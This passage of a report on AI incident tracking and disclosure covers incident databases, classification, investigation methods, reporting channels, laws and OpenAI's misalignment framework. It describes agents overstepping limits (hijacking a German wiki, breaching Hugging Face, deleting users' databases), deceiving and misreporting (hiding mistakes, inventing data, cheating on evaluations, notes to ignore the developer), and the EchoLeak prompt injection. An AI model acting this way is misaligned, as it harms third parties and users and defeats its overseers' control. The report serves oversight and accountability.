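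The delay before an incident enters the database varies just as much. The editors recorded the Hugging Face breach within the month. An OpenClaw agent tried to delete a Meta researcher's emails on 23 February, but the editors added the incident in May at the earliest. This appears to be the case that accounted for 112 posts in the Loss of Control Observatory's data.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* adds entries much faster than the AI Incident Database and is much less selective. Its total rose from about 17,629 on 14 September to about 19,533 on 1 December, or 24 entries a day, compared with 1.6 a day in the AI Incident Database's summer batch. Many of these entries describe no event that harmed anyone. Those dated 1 December include a former OpenAI researcher's warning about asset prices, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre in orbit, all labelled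 as hazards. On the same day, one entry, counted as an incident, combined a planned British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network with a real breach of Canadian government networks. A second entry covered only the Canadian breach, so the monitor counted that breach twice.

METR's 44 cases mainly reflect who publishes incidents. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, 18 from METR's own evaluations, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Judging Anthropic and OpenAI by these counts would penalise Anthropic for disclosing more. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its evaluations and included only those it thought most interesting.

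Twenty-five of the 44 cases combined overreach with deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. An agent that did erase the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, so this finding is reassuring only about these 44 cases. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

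### How a news story becomes an entry

The OECD's software turns news into entries in five steps:

1. A news service groups articles that report the same event.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither.
3. Models classify the individual articles too, and the most common label among them becomes the label of the event.
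4. A model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It works from three articles, chosen by how highly their outlets rank.
5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD's AI incident monitor chooses articles by the rank of the outlet, which favours widely read accounts over specialist reports that contain the technical detail. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the information in the entries.

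Human editors are slower but can handle uncertainty better. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) treats uncertainty about the cause, the extent of the harm and the technology involved as unavoidable. The database's editors therefore write "reportedly" and "allegedly" in most titles and keep the original reports attached for readers to consult.

### MIT's test of automated classification

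Language models now assign many of the categories that researchers later count, so MIT tested how well they do it. Two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents from the AI Incident Database under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU AI Act, cause, broad risk domain and narrower subdomain. The reviewers then agreed on final answers, and MIT compared eight models' classifications with them.

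The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their quadratic weighted kappa, the measure CLTR used to test its own scoring, was only 0.31 out of a possible 1 for severity and 0.56 for the EU risk level. Several models scored at least as high as the reviewers on severity, cause and domain without any changes to their instructions. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance.

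MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 study the models' mistakes on that scheme and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all of them added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five schemes. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

This is weak evidence that the classifications are right. MIT wrote the clarifications after seeing the errors on these ten incidents and then tested them on the same ten, so the improvement may not carry over to others. For this reason, it plans a larger study that keeps some incidents back. With ten incidents, one changed answer also moves the domain or subdomain score by ten percentage points. The kappa of 0.31 for severity is a low standard to meet. If two experts reading the same articles agree so little,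 a chart of "severe incidents by year" is unreliable whether people or models did the scoring.

MIT told the reviewers to use only the articles, so the model and two experts could agree perfectly about an event that the press got wrong, and the test would not reveal the mistake.

### The German wiki, recorded three times

The OpenAI agents made their first successful edit on DseWiki on 24 May 2026. In early September 2026 the OECD monitor held at least three entries for the episode. The summary in *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* describes it as "starting May 2023", and the entry on "covert coordination" dates it to spring 2024. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives no year and combines the wiki episode with the attack on Hugging Face.

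The wrong years probably came from the model that wrote the summaries. News stories often leave out the year (the Reuters headline had only "this spring"), and a model trained on older text may fill in a plausible one.

The Hugging Face breach already had at least five entries of its own:

- 21 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, in which the models were cheating on a cybersecurity test and stole no customer data
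- 28 July: *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, which adds four more platforms and the removal of data
- 28 July: *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, with one agent and one customer account besides Hugging Face
- 31 July: *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, on a wider investigation, with the puzzling claim that "no agents left OpenAI's network"
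- 6 August: *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, on later disclosures about how the agents had communicated

The week between the first and second entries is consistent with the OECD's warning about coverage that arrives after four days. The two entries from 28 July must have a different cause, because the software compares each new entry with existing ones and should have merged them.

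A researcher who counted entries would find eight incidents where there were two main events. Sorting by the years in the summaries would be worse, because OpenAI's agents would seem to have taken over a German wiki in 2023 and again in 2024, and a problem that first came to light in 2026 would look three years old. Sorting by entry date avoids the false years but places the wiki case in September, when the news broke, instead of May.

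Six surplus entries hardly affect a total of 19,500, but they matter a great deal in a narrow category. If a researcher looking for agents that broke out of their restrictions found these eight entries and four unrelated cases with one entry each, the count would be 12 instead of 6. The error also grows with publicity, because famous cases stay in the news for more than four days and obscure ones do not. As a result, a year with one widely reported case could appear more dangerous than a year with five cases that received no follow-up coverage.

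The OECD's published procedure includes no later step that would correct these entries. The software writes each summary when it adds the entry and checks for duplicates before the entry goes online. Anyone using the data for a count should therefore read every entry in a small category and merge duplicates by hand.

The AI Incident Database has one record of the case, *Incident 1668*, with the correct date, three attached reports and a pointer to the researchers' investigation. It also lists DseWiki, a 25-year-old website for programmers, as an "implicated AI system", though the wiki was the victim. Somebody who searched for incidents by AI system would therefore find DseWiki among the results.

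Editors have to decide what counts as one incident. The database has a separate record for a Vanderbilt University link-shortening service that OpenAI-linked agents apparently used in June, while other investigators treated such sites as part of the same activity. Von Arx's group found 23 additional sites, so the activity could count as one incident or two dozen. A database should publish its counting rule so that readers can redo the count.

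### From counts to a question about risk

Even a database without duplicates could not show whether agents were becoming more dangerous, because its count would also rise when agents were used more or incidents were reported more, as the Loss of Control Observatory's does. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose first specifying the question, in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some exposure], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" For coding agents, the question could be "Among sessions in which an agent can write to a user's files, in how many per quarter does it delete something the user wanted to keep?"

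The researcher then estimates exposure and harm per session separately for two periods. If both are rising, the problem is "escalating". If exposure is rising while harm per session falls, the problem is "mitigating", and more incidents may appear in the news even though each session has become safer. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no answer.

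Their example, about chatbots and self-harm, shows how little a count of records can reveal about the scale of harm. They found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 records described whole groups of users, so a language model's estimate of the harmful conversations behind those 12 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Records of agent incidents could have the same problem, because one may cover a single deleted folder and another a fault that affected thousands of customers.

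### What a record needs to explain an incident

For someone who wants to prevent the next incident, the cause matters more than the count. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from accident investigation, which traces an accident back through a chain of causes instead of stopping at the last mistake. They divide the causes into three groups:

- System factors are the same wherever the agent runs, such as its training, its developer's standing instructions and its scaffold.
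- Contextual factors belong to the particular occasion, such as a vague request, an unnecessary permission or a web page with malicious text.
- Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent did with its inputs. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan incorrectly.

The word "cognitive" labels visible faults in the agent's behaviour so that investigators can look for the same faults elsewhere. It does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

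In July 2026 the OECD monitor recorded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire working databases without consent. The model-written explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) attributes the deletions to a "malfunction and misalignment in interpreting user instructions and permissions". This is one of several hypotheses, and news articles are a poor basis for choosing between them.

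| Group | Possible cause of a deletion | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded finishing the task more than keeping to permissions | Training documentation and a log of changes between versions |
| System | The scaffold should have asked for confirmation and did not | Scaffold code and its logs |
| Context | The user asked for a "clean-up" without saying of what | The user's messages |
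| Context | The agent had access to a live database it did not need | A list of tools and permissions, and how the agent obtained them |
| Cognitive: observation | It overlooked a warning | The output that each tool returned |
| Cognitive: understanding | It mistook the live database for a test copy | Reasoning text |
| Cognitive: decision | It recognised the live database and deleted it anyway | Reasoning text |
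| Cognitive: execution | It ran the right command in the wrong folder | Commands, and the state of the files before and after |

The distinction between the last three rows matters most for safety. If an agent mistook a live database for a copy, the remedy is clearer labels or a confirmation step. An agent that deleted a database it had correctly identified as live has a more serious fault, which a new label would not fix. An outside observer sees the same missing data in all three cases. Reasoning text is the best evidence for separating them, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. The entry also combines several users' losses, which may have different causes.

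Ezell and colleagues had the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's or had distinguished them and followed the hidden ones anyway.

They therefore recommend that a report include the exact model and system version, a description of each tool, and any logs that are safe to share after redaction. The developer should keep other records for investigators, including the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the reasoning text, timestamps, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For severe incidents, investigators may also need access to the model and scaffold to rerun the case.

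Those logs may not last long enough to investigate an incident. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage rules. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would keep nothing. The wiki case became public 103 days after the first successful edit. If a customer's agents had done the same under a 30-day rule, the records of the first ten weeks would have been gone by then. Anyone who finds an incident should ask the operator and the developer to preserve the logs before doing anything that can wait. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage for agents that handle money or sensitive accounts, which seems a reasonable compromise with privacy.

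### What aviation and medicine can do with reports alone

Aviation and medicine both get useful warnings from incident reports without knowing how many incidents go unreported. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system to which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and it removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

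Experts issue the warnings after reading the accounts. If a pilot reports almost entering the wrong runway because two signs looked alike, an inspector can check the signs. One report can justify changing them, and nobody has to calculate how many pilots read them correctly.

Medicines regulators also look for patterns across large numbers of reports from doctors, patients and drug companies. They rarely know how many people took a drug and had no trouble, so they compare reports with other reports. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the share of a drug's reports that mention a given reaction by the same share for all other drugs. Applied to agents, it might work like this. Agent A has 200 reports, 30 of them about deleted files, and all other agents together have 1,800 reports, 90 of them about deleted files:

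(30 / 200) / (90 / 1,800) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

Deletions make up three times as large a share of the complaints about A. We can compare these shares without usage figures, because heavier use of A should increase all types of complaint about it proportionally. A high ratio is only a reason to investigate, though. If A's developer fixes some unrelated faults and the other 170 complaints about A fall to 85, the ratio rises to 5.2, even though A deletes as many files as before. A burst of publicity about deletions by A would also raise it.

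Incident reporting in medicine and aviation relies on several conditions that AI agents lack. A medicine's active ingredient stays the same from month to month, but the model behind an agent's name can change overnight. Medicines regulators use a standard vocabulary for reactions, whereas two users may describe the same agent failure as "deleted my project" and "went rogue". Doctors and pilots also learn to report incidents as part of their profession. An operator whose agent nearly wiped a server has no comparable duty, no obvious independent body to tell and no protection from an angry employer.

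Near misses are the biggest gap in incident databases. A user who stops a destructive command just in time learns something valuable about the agent but usually tells nobody. News-based databases include such cases mainly when the person affected is prominent. In November, the OECD's monitor recorded that Claude had deleted a University of Chicago law professor's lecture notes, which he later recovered. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and includes near misses and voluntary reporting channels among the main design choices for AI.

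Agent incidents can be easier to reproduce than those involving aircraft or medicines. If somebody has kept the same version of the agent, its instructions and the state of the files, an investigator can rerun the incident many times with one detail changed. A confidential reporting service for operators might therefore need only one detailed report to reproduce a fault.

### Why the shared record is still missing

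McGregor modelled the AI Incident Database on aviation and expected companies and governments to contribute their own records. Eight years later, McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped". He blames liability more than indifference. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to give that account to the person suing it, so those who understand a failure best have the strongest reason not to write it down. He cites a March 2026 jury decision holding Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits waiting.

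He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could well make products safer, but outsiders could not check what had gone wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the complete logs that Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have. Aviation deals with this conflict by protecting people who report incidents, but AI has no equivalent protection.

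McGregor also sees a commercial reason to share. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one caused. That argument should appeal most to companies with good records, so voluntary sharing might still leave out the worst cases.

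He advises governments to begin with security incidents, because they already run systems for collecting reports of software flaws and companies are used to cooperating with them. This is politically realistic, and a database of security incidents would have included the Hugging Face breach. But it might well have missed the agents on DseWiki, which OpenAI regarded as a research matter rather than a security incident.

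## Reporting a finding and getting it acted on

An entry in an incident database doesn't oblige anyone to act. To get a response, a researcher can tell the owner of the affected site, the agent's developer, the public or a government authority. That order usually makes sense because the site owner and the developer can stop the harm soonest.

### Telling the affected site

A useful notice to a site owner includes links to the affected pages, times, account names, and a request to keep the server logs.

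The owner can also contact the developer. According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. OpenAI can't have taken more than 12 days to find out, because the attack began on 9 July and OpenAI had announced it by 21 July, although Wheatley writes that it took several weeks.

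Hugging Face, a technology company, could investigate an attack on itself, but the moderator of DseWiki took the agents' posts for spam. Notifying a site therefore works worst when the site is neglected, and neglected sites are also where researchers find agents most easily. It also protects only that site, while the same agents may be active on dozens.

### Telling the developer in private

A developer can check its logs, stop its agents on every site at once, and correct a researcher who has blamed the wrong company. Researchers set a deadline in case the developer does nothing. People who find a software flaw usually tell its maker first and publish after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

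A long delay before publication is justified for only some findings about agents. If strangers can hijack an agent, early publication puts its users at risk, so waiting 90 days may be reasonable. If the agents acted on their own and have since stopped, a few days should be enough for the developer to check the facts. Without a set date, the developer can keep asking for more time, so the researcher should name the publication date in the first message and say what would justify moving it, such as evidence that the attribution is wrong.

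The researchers who found the wiki posts did not give OpenAI advance notice. Giving a few days' notice would have been only a small disadvantage to them, although OpenAI could then have announced the case first and described it as it chose.

It can be difficult to know where to report a finding. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields. Most had a standard field for the model's name but not for its version or the product through which the user reached it, which developers also need.

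Some reporting channels exclude much of what field researchers find. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty that rewards outsiders for reporting certain risks (OpenAI, 2026). A report that attackers can hijack an agent qualifies only if the attack works at least half the time. Reports of other harmful actions by an agent must show "plausible and material harm". Both rules refer to OpenAI's products, so a report about research agents on a wiki would probably have needed an exception.

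### A standard flaw report

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) propose a standard form, the AI Flaw Report, which records the system, the time, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend measuring how often relevant prompts produce that output. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including developers, app makers and government agencies, and later to the public. This would help when an agent combines one company's model with another's scaffold and the finder can't tell which is at fault.

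Field researchers often can't reproduce a fault or say how common it is. The people who found the wiki posts, for example, could not rerun OpenAI's agents and did not know how many agents had received the same task. If a developer required steps to reproduce the fault, it would reject most field findings. For these findings, it should instead accept preserved traces and look for the matching logs itself.

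A tool, also called FLARE-AI, puts part of the proposal into practice. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A user fills in at least six fields, and the tool produces a report for several developers, security bodies and databases at once. At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly, so users had to download the report and send it to the rest themselves.

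### Protection for the researcher

Researchers who report a flaw can lose their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues write that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. They also describe colleagues who delayed work or chose less sensitive topics because they feared suspension. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions, so it shows that the fear exists but not how many studies it has stopped.

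"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Companies may worry that anyone misusing a model could claim to be a researcher, so the paper suggests letting universities or nonprofits vouch for people, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Longpre and Appel's proposals a year later included legal wording that companies could adopt.

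In 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if somebody else sues over authorised research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Adopters can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check for it before they start. The US Justice Department has had a policy since 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but HackerOne's Ilona Cohen said the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

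Individual companies' terms are narrower. Anthropic defines good-faith research in its disclosure policy as testing solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and it asks researchers to notify the company before telling anyone else. OpenAI selects outside testers for commissioned work and pays for some reports, but its Safety Bug Bounty announcement contains no promise not to sue or suspend researchers. A study of how often an agent ignores instructions might not count as security research under either company's terms.

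Researchers who only read public traces can work without an account, so they need these promises mainly when they try to reproduce what they saw.

### Publication

A researcher can publish a finding without the developer's cooperation. Publishing lets other people check the evidence and reaches site owners the researcher could not have identified. It can also get answers that private questions do not. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reported Ryan as saying that the company refused to answer. OpenAI confirmed the wiki findings within a day of their publication.

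But publication works mainly for stories that interest journalists. Thousands of agents conspiring on a German wiki made headlines around the world, whereas an agent that quietly deletes tests in a calendar library would not. A company can also answer selectively. OpenAI's statement, for example, left out when the company had learned of the posts.

### Telling an authority

Authorities can compel answers from developers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models for supplying incomplete information, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

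Outsiders have little influence over what an authority does with a report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, anyone may report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. CalMatters (2025) reported that people can't use public records requests to get incident reports made by companies or their employees. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report to the legislature, first due on 1 January 2027, and a researcher may hear nothing until then. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation for making reports, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

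### What developers must report

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice for these models | Companies that signed it | Includes serious cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The same | 5 days for such breaches, 15 for such harm, from when the company becomes aware |
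| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authority | At most 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
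| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that one occurred |

Articles 55 and 73 of the EU AI Act are easy to confuse. Nolan attributes time limits of 15 days and two days to Article 55, but the wording of that article quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* contains no number of days. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains Article 73 and explicitly excludes Article 55.

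Article 73 has also been delayed. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from August 2026. An amendment in July then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

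New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The public will also be able to report incidents, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office in charge may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports.

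### Would these laws have covered the wiki?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Spam on a wiki that hardly anyone used is hard to fit into that list. The Next Web also concluded that the case fitted neither the 5-day nor the 15-day category of the code, which OpenAI has signed. Article 55 may not apply either, because its duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this model was ever released. Article 73 would not have applied even if it had been in force, because looking up statistics for a test is not a high-risk use.

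OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed on 7 September that the Commission had received it, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He said the Commission was looking into the matter and remained in close contact with the company, but would not say when the report had arrived. Neither side has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. Under the Commission's instructions, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI may simply have been cautious.

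If the 15-day limit applied and people at OpenAI understood the posts when they first visited on 21 June, the report was due by 6 July, two months before the Commission confirmed having it. The June visits suggest that people at OpenAI did notice the agents, although The Next Web says nobody there caught them and faults the system for depending on the developer to notice first. The weakness in this case was more likely that people who had noticed did not have to tell anyone.

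Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The wiki agents were answering questions about statistics, so the exception for tests probably would not apply. They shared ways around their restrictions, but only their reasoning text could show whether they meant to deceive OpenAI.

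The last condition is the hardest to meet. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. Copying answers falls far short of that, although one could argue that thousands of agents coordinating against their instructions made a loss of control more likely. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right about the wiki, but the wording is open to argument, and the developer is the first to judge whether an event qualifies.

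The RAISE Act was not yet in force. Its final version adopts some of California's key definitions, so the same argument would probably arise in New York. Its reporting deadline is also easier to delay than California's. According to the governor's memorandum on the original bill, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company that is still deliberating has not missed any deadline.

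### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI filled part of this gap voluntarily on 16 September 2026 with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, whether or not it harmed anyone. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents* that any employee may flag a case, which safety and alignment teams then place on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but legal or security obligations can delay the details.

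The company published its first six reports the same day.

| What the models did | Could an outsider have seen it? |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model wrote itself notes that included directions to ignore its developer; OpenAI found 27 | No |
| Models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data | No |
| A model looked for leaked credentials, then made up earnings figures it couldn't find | Perhaps the services it searched |
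| Models twice uploaded task material to public file hosts without asking the user | Yes, with the link |
| Models in separate training runs exchanged answers through an internal software store | No |
| Agents shared a workbook on public file hosts despite instructions to use only local files | Yes, with the link |

At least three of the six left nothing a field researcher could find, so the framework reveals behaviour that outside observation cannot. OpenAI describes all six as observed in the previous six months, yet the uploads to file hosts took place in October and January. Either OpenAI discovered the uploads months later or it described the period loosely. If the company takes half a year to notice an event, a six-day target is a poor guide to how soon the public will hear of it.

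The wiki case would probably have gone on the track without a target because it affected someone else's site. If an employee had flagged it on Monday 22 June and OpenAI had treated it as ready for disclosure, the report would have been due on 30 June, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If it had needed a minor investigation, the report would have been due around 9 July, the day the attack began. Outsiders most need early warning when a case affects third parties, so they should at least get an initial notice of such cases by a fixed date.

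Critics mainly object that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. Before the framework appeared, Johnston said that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for wider laws. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal, but only to OpenAI's senior leadership. If staff had flagged 60 cases and the company had published six, readers would not know about the other 54. OpenAI could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many cases employees flag, how many it rejects and why. It has said it wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

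The first six reports also can't show whether OpenAI meets the deadlines, because it released them together with the framework. Later reports can show this only if each gives the date an employee flagged the case. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Anthropic reports many incidents in its system cards, but it publishes each card when it releases a model, not within a set time after an incident.

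### Has outside observation changed anything?

Outsiders have most clearly influenced what companies disclose. OpenAI told the public nothing about the wiki in the 75 days between the first visit from its network and the researchers' publication, then confirmed the case a day later. The publication is almost the only plausible explanation for that timing.

The researchers very probably also influenced when the framework appeared, since OpenAI promised it in its response to their findings and delivered it 11 days later. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI would have produced something similar anyway. In July, more than six weeks before anyone outside the company wrote about the wiki, OpenAI had published an account of a misbehaving internal model, which Mowshowitz (2026) praised as candid in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. The Hugging Face breach had also added to the pressure on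 OpenAI.

Outsiders probably prompted the report to the Commission if OpenAI filed it after 4 September, but they can't have if OpenAI filed it earlier. The filing date is unknown, and the Commission could settle the question by disclosing it.

Some changes came too early for the wiki findings to have caused them. In August OpenAI paused training of its Astra model for two weeks. The pause followed the Hugging Face breach, but according to a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman said OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company's own observations therefore explain at least part of the decision. The agents on DseWiki stopped in June, when no outside researcher knew about them. California and New York passed their laws before the agents had posted anything.

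Regulators have responded more to the breach than to the wiki. The Next Web reported that 15 states had demanded that evidence about the breach be preserved. It also reported that California's attorney general was said to be investigating. The breach is also the best evidence that an outside warning can start a company's response, since OpenAI had not known about the attack. However, the warning came from the victim, not from a researcher.

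Complaints have changed how at least one operator runs its agents. Sage, which runs AI Village, had known for over a month that its agents were emailing strangers, but it told the agents to stop only after Rob Pike complained publicly. This timing is good evidence that his complaint prompted the change. There is no comparable evidence that a field study has made a developer's models less likely to misbehave. Showing that would require testing a model before and after a change the developer made in response to the study.

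Researchers with many similar findings could directly measure how often reporting leads to a fix. Suppose a researcher finds 200 software projects that give their agents permission to delete a live database, and can write to only 100 maintainers a week. The researcher picks the first 100 at random. If 60 of them have removed the permission by the end of the week, compared with 10 of the 100 not yet notified, the notices caused about 50 of the 60 changes. The comparison delays nobody's warning, because the researcher could not have written to everyone in the first week.
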